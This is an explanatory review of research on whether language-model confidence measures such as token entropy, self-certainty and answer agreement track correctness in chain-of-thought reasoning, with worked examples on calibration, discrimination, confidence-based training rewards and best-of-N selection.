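# Whether model confidence tracks correctness in chain-of-thought reasoning

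## What does it mean for a model's confidence to track correctness?

A language model assigns probabilities to the text it writes, and researchers treat the concentration of those probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence. Much recent work on machine reasoning rests on the premise that a model's answer is more often right when it works through the problem confidently. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find this premise behind several practices: ranking candidate answers by confidence, stopping a line of reasoning once confidence is high enough, and using confidence to train models.

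Whether confidence tracks correctness matters most in training. Developers usually teach a model to reason by checking its final answers against a key and rewarding the right ones. Some newer methods drop the key and reward the model for being confident. If confident reasoning is more often right, confidence can serve as a somewhat noisy substitute for the key. Otherwise, the training reinforces confident mistakes, and nothing in the procedure itself would reveal this.

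### Tokens, traces and rewards

Language models write in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has a hundred thousand entries or more. It converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, called the next-token distribution. A program draws one token at random from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. Because the draws are random, the model can produce different text each time it runs on the same problem.

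A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it gives an answer. A trace is the full text of one chain of thought and its final answer. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then post-train it, usually starting with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good replies. They often also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own traces, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring traces more likely.

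With a verifiable reward, the score comes from a checker. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple version for mathematics, in which the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a fixed rule can compare it with the known solution. This works only where known solutions exist. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues point out that producing these solutions takes human work, and that reliable ones are hard to get once models match or pass human experts in a field.

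A confidence reward needs no solutions. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, kept an existing reinforcement learning procedure and swapped the checker for a confidence score. In their main experiments the model wrote seven attempts at each problem. The procedure scored every attempt and converted the scores into training signals:

signal for attempt i = (score of i − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

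Attempts with a positive signal become more probable, and the others become less probable. The empirical justification is that models are often less confident on unfamiliar tasks, and that higher confidence "frequently correlates with correctness". He et al. sort these methods into two groups, those that score a trace by the model's own probabilities and those that score it by whether other traces reach the same answer. Both assume that confidence is positively linked to correctness.

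### The formulas

Let p(v) be the probability of token v at one position, V the vocabulary size, and n the number of tokens in a trace. Logarithms are natural, so entropy is in nats.

Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution is at one position:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when a single token holds all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Low entropy means high confidence, so researchers score a whole trace by averaging the entropy over its positions and negating the result.

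Average log-probability looks only at the tokens that the program actually drew, written yₜ for position t:

(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ), summed over the n positions

The probability of a whole text shrinks with every added token, so without dividing by n, long traces would always get low confidence scores. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average, so it gives the same confidence ranking. At any one position, entropy equals the negative log-probability of the drawn token, averaged over many draws.

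Self-certainty comes from Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It measures the distance of the next-token distribution from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token probability 1/V. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

KL(U‖p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V · p(v)), summed over all tokens v

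A trace's score is the average over its positions. The score is zero for a uniform distribution and has no upper limit, and a higher score means more confidence. Kang and colleagues preferred this measure partly because, in their tests on a small Llama model, it barely varied with response length, while the other measures they tried favoured longer responses. Zhao and colleagues used it as their reward.

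Answer entropy moves from tokens to answers. In the notation of Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, slightly simplified, q is the problem, c the reasoning written so far, and a runs over the possible final answers:

H(A | q, c) = −Σ p(a | q, c) log p(a | q, c)

A model's uncertainty about its final answer falls when its reasoning narrows the set of likely answers, whichever answer becomes more probable. An answer may span many tokens, so one usually cannot calculate this uncertainty from a single next-token distribution. One can estimate it by having the model answer repeatedly from the same point in its reasoning and counting how often each answer appears.

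### Two distributions over four tokens

These measures can disagree about which of two distributions is the more confident. Take a vocabulary of only four tokens.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.49, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Token entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.59 nats | 0.75 nats |
| Self-certainty (higher is more confident) | 0.90 | 1.61 |
| Log-probability of the likeliest token | −0.16 | −0.69 |

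By entropy, P is more confident. By self-certainty, Q is, and by a wide margin, although Q is an even choice between two tokens.

The reversal occurs because the two measures weight tokens differently. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so the two unlikely tokens in Q contribute only 0.05 of its 0.75 nats. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, here a quarter, so each unlikely token in Q adds 0.98 to the score, while the two likely ones together subtract only 0.34. A high score thus reflects how improbable the unlikely tokens are. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) interprets a high score as a sign that the probability is concentrated on a small subset of the vocabulary, which is true of Q. But that subset contains two tokens, and if one begins a correct step and the other a mistake, the score is high even though the model is about equally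 likely to choose either.

A derivative in Kang and colleagues' appendix supports the same conclusion. As a token's logit increases, self-certainty changes at the rate p(v) − 1/V. For Q, the rates are 0.25 and 0.24 for the two leading tokens and −0.245 for each of the others. Self-certainty therefore rises fastest when the logits of both leading tokens increase together and those of the other two decrease, which does almost nothing to favor one leading token over the other.

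In a real vocabulary, the equal weights fall on tens of thousands of tokens that would make no sense at that position. Zhou and colleagues compute self-certainty over only the twenty most probable tokens, so two papers that report "self-certainty" may be reporting different quantities. The measures have more in common when used as training rewards. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove for a simplified model that rewarding any of low token entropy, high average log-probability or high self-certainty lowers the model's entropy. The three measures can still favour different traces during training.

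### Confident about what?

Token entropy, average log-probability and self-certainty measure a model's confidence in the wording of a trace, which can differ from its confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or in a full sentence. Its probabilities are spread over three openings, although its answer is always the same. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model can be confident about each token but uncertain about the overall meaning of its answer. For example, one token sampled early in a trace may determine which method the model uses, and the later tokens are then easy to predict whether or not that method is correct.

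Average confidence over a trace also depends on things unrelated to reasoning. Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens by type in five models and found that punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits have higher average confidence than word-like tokens on all four measures they tried. The later fragments of a split word have higher confidence than the first, presumably because they only complete a spelling. A trace with more formulas can therefore score as more confident without being any better. Kang and colleagues found that responses containing no answer scored as highly confident when measured by perplexity, often because the text had stopped early or begun to repeat itself, and repetition is very easy to predict.

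Answer entropy measures confidence in the final answer. Agreement is a rougher measure of the same thing, but it doesn't require access to probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) defines agreement as the share of sampled traces whose final answer matches the most common one. If five traces out of eight end in 12, agreement is 0.625, and majority voting returns 12. For free-form answers, researchers first have to decide which strings count as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues do this with a second language model, which reduces each response to a short standard form.

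Finally, a model can state its confidence in words or numbers, such as "80% sure", when a prompt asks for it. A hybrid method called P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true, but measures confidence by the probability of the token for "true" rather than by a stated confidence.

Stated confidence and agreement between traces evidently carry different information. Del and colleagues tested three reasoning models on mathematics and measured how well these signals separated right from wrong answers, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The stated confidence of a single trace scored 71.3, while an average of stated confidence and agreement, using two traces per problem, scored 84.2. A gain that large from one extra trace would be hard to explain if both signals measured the same thing.

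*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows that different measures of a model's confidence can move in opposite directions. It tested short factual questions in conversation, without long reasoning, so it bears only indirectly on reasoning traces. When a user sent a follow-up message to one Qwen model, the model's stated confidence tended to fall, while the probability of its answer text often rose on the same turns. P(True) hardly moved unless the user argued for a wrong answer. A report that confidence rose is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

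### Three meanings of "tracks"

The model's probabilities determine all of these scores, but whether an answer is right depends on facts outside the model. "Confidence tracks correctness" can describe at least three different relationships between the scores and correctness.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A perfect score is zero. Another measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

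Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, given one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

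A confidence score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers ten problems, getting five right with a confidence of 0.99 each and five wrong with a confidence of 0.95 each. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, and a user who accepted only answers above 0.97 would accept no wrong answers. But with one bin for each confidence level, the calibration error is half of 0.01 plus half of 0.95, or 0.48. If all ten confidences were 0.5 instead, the calibration error would drop to zero and AUROC to 0.5, since the score would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Even the Brier score, which is meant to penalize uninformative forecasts, would be better with the constant confidence, at 0.25 against 0.45.

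Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, while predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes expected calibration error towards zero. They consider calibration the more useful property once a model is in use, because people act on the numbers. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for their study, reasoning that stated confidence and agreement are often on the wrong scale but still rank answers well. Self-certainty is not a probability and can exceed 1, so unless it is converted, it can be evaluated with AUROC but not for calibration.

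Real models show both mismatches. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports several model families whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but had a high calibration error. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence, agreement between samples and a signal from the model's internal states had calibration errors of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, although the question sets differed somewhat. The paper also broke down the Brier score more finely to measure resolution, the part of the score that reflects how well a signal separates cases with different outcomes. Agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

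*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROC values for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a model is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until only 5% of the remaining ones are wrong also discards 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, this still discards about 28% of them.

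### Across problems and within one

Discrimination covers two abilities. A score may separate problems that the model usually solves from problems that it usually fails, or it may separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Zhou and colleagues construct an example in which the score has only the first ability. A model makes ten attempts at each of two problems. On the easy problem, nine attempts are right and all ten score 1. On the hard problem, one attempt is right and all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty attempts gives 100 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. The score ranks 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and ranks one in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 0.9. Within either problem, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

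Changing the two scores to 0.9 and 0.1 would match the success rates exactly and make the score perfectly calibrated as well, but it would still be useless for choosing among attempts. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, using success rates of 95% and 5%, and then show that the problem occurs in practice. Across nine models and four sets of problems, they used different confidence scores to weight the votes in majority voting. The best-calibrated score was a plain yes-or-no self-rating, with a calibration error of 0.005 after rescaling. It ranked the right attempt above the wrong one in 52.2% of same-problem pairs, and a ten-trace vote weighted by it used 10% fewer traces than an ordinary vote would need for equal accuracy. P(True) had six times the calibration error, but it ranked 62.3% of the pairs correctly and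 used 46% fewer traces.

Most published AUROC figures pool attempts from many problems, which hides how well confidence separates right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, 99% of their pairs of one right and one wrong attempt came from two different problems. One of their confidence measures, the gap between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, ranked the right attempt higher in 80.1% of different-problem pairs but only 58.3% of same-problem pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because same-problem pairs were too rare to lower it much.

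A confidence reward depends on the weaker one. The training signal that Zhao and colleagues use compares each attempt's score only with the scores of other attempts at the same problem. Adding 10 to every score in the group, or doubling them all, does not change the signals, so calibration is irrelevant to them. A score that reflects only the problem's difficulty is the same for every attempt, so training on it cannot favor right attempts over wrong ones.

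## Why should confidence track correctness at all?

A model's confidence depends only on its own probabilities, but the correctness of its answer does not, so a link between the two needs an explanation. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues reviewed the proposed explanations and found that none fully accounts for the link. Many papers use the link without explaining it.

### Two common explanations

One explanation is that each reasoning step rules out some answers, so uncertainty falls as the model reasons. But a mistaken step also rules out answers, sometimes including the right one. Falling uncertainty therefore tracks correctness only if the right answer usually remains among the options, which the explanation assumes rather than shows.

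Mathematical versions of this idea measure something other than the model's confidence. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, estimated how much information a model's internal states carry about the right answer, y, and proved an upper bound on the chance of a wrong one:

P(error) ≤ ½ [H(y) − information about y in the model's internal states]

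Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the right answer before the reasoning starts. More information about y lowers the bound on errors. But calculating that information requires knowing the right answer, and the formula does not include the model's own entropy.

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, assume each correct step helps predict the right answer. They measure a step's contribution by training a second model, the supervisor, to predict the right answer from the first model's reasoning. Suppose the first model always fails to carry a ten, so its answers are exactly 10 too low. The supervisor can learn to add 10, so the reasoning carries full information about the right answer even though the first model is confident in a wrong one.

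The other common explanation is that training models to be right makes their confidence reflect correctness. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, tested three reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics questions and one set of graduate-level science questions. Right answers had lower average token entropy than wrong ones for every model on every set, for example 0.244 against 0.447 bits for a Qwen3 model on one mathematics set. In Llama 3.3 70B, which they describe as lacking advanced reinforcement learning, the averages were 0.242 and 0.255 bits, and the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that advanced post-training creates the link between entropy and correctness.

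That comparison is weak evidence about training, because Llama differs from the other models in much more than its post-training. Llama was also tested only on the science questions, where entropy was mostly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the reasoning models too. The explanation also lacks a mechanism by which training on final answers would make a model's uncertainty partway through a trace depend on whether the trace is heading towards the right answer.

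### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues turn what these explanations take for granted into an explicit condition. It compares two quantities before and after a reasoning step. Let q be the problem, c the reasoning before the step, c′ the reasoning including the step, and A* the set of valid answers. The entropy reduction is

δ = H(A | q, c) − H(A | q, c′)

and the true-answer gain is

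Δ* = log p(A* | q, c′) − log p(A* | q, c)

The entropy reduction is positive when the model becomes more certain of its final answer, whatever that answer is. The true-answer gain is positive when the valid answers become more probable.

Neither sign determines the other, because entropy depends on the sizes of the probabilities and not on which answers they belong to. If the right answer and a wrong one swap probabilities, entropy stays the same. In the following example, a single step makes a model much more certain and much less likely to be right:

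| | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.09 nats |
| After the step | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.52 nats |

Entropy falls by 0.57 nats while the probability of the right answer drops from 0.4 to 0.1, a true-answer gain of log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. The opposite can happen when a model becomes less confident in a wrong answer. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.05 to 0.4 and there is only one wrong alternative, entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.67 nats.

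The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption allows for such steps but requires that they not dominate. At every position in a trace where entropy can fall, the average true-answer gain among the steps that reduce entropy must be positive:

E[Δ* | δ > 0] > 0

The average is over problems and the reasoning the model generates. The assumption places no condition on steps that leave entropy unchanged or raise it.

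Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that falling entropy alone doesn't guarantee that confidence tracks correctness. In their counterexample, a right and a wrong answer each start with probability 0.5, and the next token moves the right answer's probability to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats either way. The average probability of the right answer stays at 0.5, but its average log-probability falls by 0.51, because the logarithm falls more between 0.5 and 0.1 than it rises between 0.5 and 0.9.

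The average probability stays the same because the probability of a final answer before a step is the average of its probabilities after each possible step, weighted by how likely the model is to take that step. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same rule, the martingale property, as a standard for rational belief, under which a reasoner should not be able to predict which way its beliefs will move. For a model's final answer, the rule holds by arithmetic, because the probability before the step already accounts for all the reasoning still to come. The average true-answer gain over all possible steps can therefore never be positive, however well trained the model is. The assumption can hold only if the right answer loses probability mainly on steps that do not reduce entropy.

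A case with two answers shows when this happens. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.7, and the next step moves it to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance. Only the move to 0.9 reduces entropy, so the assumption holds. If the right answer instead starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal chance, only the move to 0.1 reduces entropy, so the assumption fails. Unless a step reverses the order of the two answers, entropy falls exactly when the leading answer gains probability. With two answers, the assumption therefore amounts to saying that the answer that is already more probable is usually the right one. That is probably true of problems within a model's ability and false of problems beyond it.

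### What training contributes

Base models learn by adjusting their probabilities to make the text in a large corpus as likely as possible. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to bringing the model's distribution closer to that of the corpus. They also prove that if the reasoning in the corpus contains information about the answer that follows, then so does the reasoning of any model that matches the corpus closely enough.

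However, the theorem applies whether the answer is right or wrong. Its conditions would hold for a corpus of solutions that make various early mistakes and follow them through to various wrong answers. They would fail if every question had one answer, always the right one, because the question alone would then determine the answer and the reasoning would add no information about it. The proof therefore doesn't cover a model that learns from correct solutions, which is the case we would most like it to cover.

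Nakkiran and colleagues describe another way text prediction could connect confidence to correctness. If a model's favorite answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where the model gives it 70% of the time, making that answer somewhat less likely on all these questions would improve the model's predictions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They then assume that pretraining already makes every such improvement that is easy to learn. They prove only part of the remaining step, that these adjustments are easy to learn, by showing that the adjustment is simple to compute if the model can estimate, from the start of its response, how likely it is to end up at its favorite answer.

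On hard problems, a model that reasons usually can't estimate this, because it has to work through the problem to find its answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that chain of thought could break calibration, and tested this in over 650 experiments on four model families. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned through mathematics problems. On grade-school problems they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin. Underconfidence is a calibration failure, but a model's confidence may still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Even so, this account of why confidence should match accuracy doesn't apply once models reason.

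Text prediction has two further limits. The first is that a base model would make errors even if its corpus contained none, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of questions about birthdays wrong. A calibrated model would at least spread its probability over many dates, so its wrong answers would have low confidence. The second limit is that a model learns to continue text written by people but has to continue its own text when it reasons. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), earlier work found that entropy per token starts out in line with a model's actual prediction error and then rises as the generated text gets longer, so entropy can change with length alone.

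Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, keeps the same objective but changes the text. When the examples end in the right answer, the model learns to imitate reasoning that leads to it. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that this encourages steps that reduce uncertainty about the right answer in particular.

For reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, do have a theorem. The reward depends only on the final answer, but they prove that it also makes correct reasoning more likely, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let m be the share of traces with correct reasoning, a the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, b the chance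 after flawed reasoning, and s the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of attempts, the average training signals are

correct reasoning: (1 − m)(a − b) / s

flawed reasoning: −m(a − b) / s

With m = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, these are about +1.00 and −0.43. The signs stay the same for any a greater than b, so training favors correct reasoning even though a flawed trace that reaches the right answer by luck receives the full reward.

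A reward based only on whether an answer is right does not train a model to match its confidence to its accuracy. *SanSi* (2026) notes that the expected reward is the probability the model gives to the right option, which is highest when all the probability is on one option. A model whose best guess is right 60% of the time therefore gets the highest expected reward by always giving that guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that a reward for an answer with a stated confidence encourages accurate confidence only if it includes a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a related effect in three versions of one Mistral model. The base and supervised versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained on preferences between responses was clearly miscalibrated. Post-trained models in their study were typically overconfident.

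Reinforcement learning can therefore make right answers more common while weakening the connection between confidence and accuracy. As Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues acknowledge, no one has derived the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption from any of these training objectives, so the evidence for it is experimental.

### Sixteen models on four sets of problems

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), arithmetic problems with varied wording (SVAMP), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and competition algebra (MATH). Each model wrote one trace per problem. At regular points along the trace, the researchers used sixteen continuations to estimate the entropy of the model's answers and the probability of the correct one.

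For each trace, they then computed an alignment coefficient, the correlation between answer entropy and the negative log-probability of the right answer. The coefficient is positive when the right answer tends to gain probability as entropy falls, and negative when it tends to lose probability. The table gives the average coefficient for each model and set of problems.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
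|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | base | 0.682 | 0.603 | 0.344 | −0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | tuned | 0.744 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | base | 0.783 | 0.663 | 0.698 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | tuned | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.849 | 0.726 |
| Gemma-2-2B | base | −0.530 | 0.169 | −0.208 | −0.560 |
| Gemma-2-2B | tuned | 0.522 | 0.462 | 0.578 | 0.214 |
| Gemma-2-9B | base | −0.297 | 0.302 | −0.097 | −0.617 |
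| Gemma-2-9B | tuned | 0.641 | 0.466 | 0.793 | 0.509 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | base | −0.361 | 0.424 | −0.366 | −0.204 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | tuned | 0.576 | 0.399 | 0.545 | 0.039 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | base | −0.315 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.393 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | tuned | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.712 | 0.487 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | base | −0.005 | 0.267 | 0.510 | −0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | tuned | 0.499 | 0.802 | 0.701 | −0.541 |
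| DeepSeek-Chat-7B | tuned | 0.346 | 0.295 | 0.143 | −0.128 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-7B | tuned on R1 traces | 0.795 | 0.593 | 0.783 | −0.775 |

Six of the models appear in both a base and a tuned version, which gives 24 comparisons, and the tuned version has the higher coefficient in 23 of them. On GSM8K, tuning raises LLaMA-3.1-8B's coefficient from −0.315 to 0.755. This is good evidence that post-training strengthens the link between confidence and correctness.

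It is less clear that base models lack this link. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that entropy reduction is not reliably aligned with the right answer in base models, but both Qwen base models have clearly positive coefficients on the three easier sets. On GSM8K, the larger one scores above every tuned Gemma and LLaMA model. The Qwen models may be closer to tuned models than the label "base" suggests. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes pretraining on data from the company's specialized mathematics models and on synthetic text filtered for quality by reward models. If so, the Qwen results fit the view that exposure to good solutions creates the link, but they also show that the label "base" does not reliably indicate whether a model has it.

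To test the role of training more directly, the researchers fine-tuned the Gemma-2-2B base model on worked GSM8K solutions and measured the coefficient every 25 steps. It began negative, rose steadily and stayed positive. Since the model was otherwise the same, fine-tuning must have caused the change. But the solutions also taught the model to finish in a fixed answer format, and the study counted all answers its program couldn't read as the same "null" answer. Some of the rise could therefore come from the model learning the format.

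The null answer may also help explain the lowest coefficient in the table, −0.775 for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled on MATH. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute weak results on MATH to problems that exceed a model's ability, which is plausible for the small base models. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the 7B distilled Qwen model solves 92.8% of a 500-problem sample from MATH. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that this model uses about 4,100 tokens on average on the same sample, while the test allowed at most 600 per generation. Many of its continuations probably ended before reaching an answer. If all sixteen are null, entropy is zero, so a capable model can look confident in a wrong answer. If three reach the right answer and the rest are null, the right answer becomes more probable but entropy also rises, to 0.48 nats, which pushes the correlation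 down.

The study lists only this model as having had reinforcement learning, but according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the distilled model's developers used only supervised fine-tuning, on 800,000 samples generated with the larger R1 model. The table therefore doesn't cleanly test what reinforcement learning adds. The tuned Qwen2.5-14B also has stronger alignment than the distilled model on every set.

Several checks on 100 GSM8K problems support the basic measurement. Shuffling the tokens of the reasoning so far cut the coefficient of the Qwen2.5-3B base model from 0.682 to −0.132, so the result depends on the content of the reasoning and not just its length. Doubling the number of continuations and varying the sampling temperature left the coefficients of four models clearly positive. But sixteen continuations are still a coarse sample. An answer with a true probability of 5% is missing from all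 sixteen about 44% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the logarithm is undefined unless one substitutes another value.

None of this tests the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption itself. That would require estimating the average true-answer gain among entropy-reducing steps at every position, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. Their coefficient instead pools rises and falls in entropy along a whole trace and measures how consistently the two quantities move together, not how much the right answer gains. It also describes entropy falling in the ordinary course of reasoning, and they note that it is still unknown whether deliberately lowering entropy would make a model's answers more accurate.

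## Among several attempts at one problem, is the most confident more often right?

Researchers can test this with best-of-N selection. They have a model attempt each problem many times, keep only the most confident attempt, and check its answer.

### Selecting by self-certainty

Kang and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They sampled 64 responses per problem, discarded those without a readable answer, and applied different selection rules to the same responses. The baseline takes the first readable answer, which amounts to picking one at random. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 8 and with 64 attempts on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (grade-school problems).

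| Selection rule | MATH, 8 | MATH, 64 | GSM8K, 8 | GSM8K, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 49.1 | 49.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Trace with the lowest perplexity | 53.3 | 52.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Trace with the highest self-certainty | 54.6 | 56.7 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Majority voting | 58.6 | 63.4 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| Voting weighted by confidence rank | 58.9 | 64.1 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| Trained step-by-step grader | not tested | not tested | 93.5 | 95.2 |

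For this model, the most self-certain of 64 traces on MATH is right 7.6 percentage points more often than an arbitrary one. But majority voting, which ignores the model's probabilities, gains 14.3 points from the same traces.

For training, the self-certainty row matters most, because a self-certainty reward takes no account of how many traces share an answer. With eight attempts, about as many as Zhao and colleagues used, the most self-certain trace is right on 54.6% of MATH problems, against 49.1% for an arbitrary one. A reward could build on that difference, but it would still give its highest score to a wrong trace on 45% of the problems. (On some of those, all eight attempts are wrong.)

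The grader, a separate 7B model trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution, picked a right answer on 95.2% of the GSM8K problems, so at least that many had a right trace among the 64. Choosing by self-certainty therefore missed an available right answer on at least 6% of the problems. The grader did no better than majority voting at predicting the output of short programs, where it scored 48.6% and majority voting scored 50.4%.

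Confidence is more useful for tasks like writing code, where majority voting doesn't work because two correct programs rarely match word for word. Choosing the most self-certain of 64 programs raised Llama's score on a coding benchmark from 18.1% to 21.9%, and a 32B Qwen coding model's score from 52.1% to 55.4%.

On mathematics, the results for a reasoning model fell in the same order as Llama's. In a single run on medium-difficulty MATH problems, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.4% with the first readable answer, 84.1% with the most self-certain of 64 answers and 87.6% with majority voting. The order was also the same for stated confidence on factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and sampled 16 answers to each trivia question. A single answer was right 74.7% of the time, the most confident one 77.8% and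 the majority answer 78.6%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the 16 included one would have scored 87.2%.

### Combining confidence with votes

Kang and colleagues combined the two signals with a rule adapted from Borda voting, an election method in which a candidate gets more points for a higher rank. They rank the N traces by self-certainty, and the trace at rank r gives its answer

v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p votes

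The exponent p sets how much a trace's rank affects the weight of its vote. At p = 0 all votes have equal weight, which is majority voting. As p grows, the top-ranked trace eventually outweighs all the others combined.

One example is a GSM8K problem about a man who buys 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that. The correct total is $64, for eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3. In Llama's most confident trace, each glass cost 60% as much as the one before, and the total was $12.50. In three other traces, the first glass cost $5 and the remaining fifteen cost $3 each, for a total of $50.

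| Rank | Answer | Self-certainty | Votes at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 17.13 | 6 |
| 2 | 64 | 16.94 | 5 |
| 3 | 64 | 16.36 | 4 |
| 4 | 50 | 16.21 | 3 |
| 5 | 50 | 16.13 | 2 |
| 6 | 50 | 15.87 | 1 |

The most confident trace and the majority answer are both wrong, but the ranked vote picks the correct answer, 64, which gets nine votes against six for each of the others. Any exponent between about 0.5 and 2.5 would give the same result.

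Weighting each vote by its raw self-certainty would not have worked. The answer 12.5 would total 17.1, 64 would total 33.3 and 50 would total 48.2, so the majority would still win. Two traces would need about one and a half times the weight of the others to beat three, but the highest score is only 8% above the lowest. On MATH with 64 samples, summing the raw scores gave 63.5%, almost the same as majority voting.

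Ranked voting did better, but only slightly. Kang and colleagues suggest an exponent of p = 1.2 for 32 or more samples. At the largest sample size they tested on each benchmark, this beat majority voting by 0.7 points on MATH and about 0.4 on two others, but gained nothing on GSM8K. The MATH gain is probably slightly overstated, since they compared exponents on the same problems. Too large an exponent lowers accuracy. At p = 2, accuracy on MATH with 64 samples fell to 60.0%, below majority voting.

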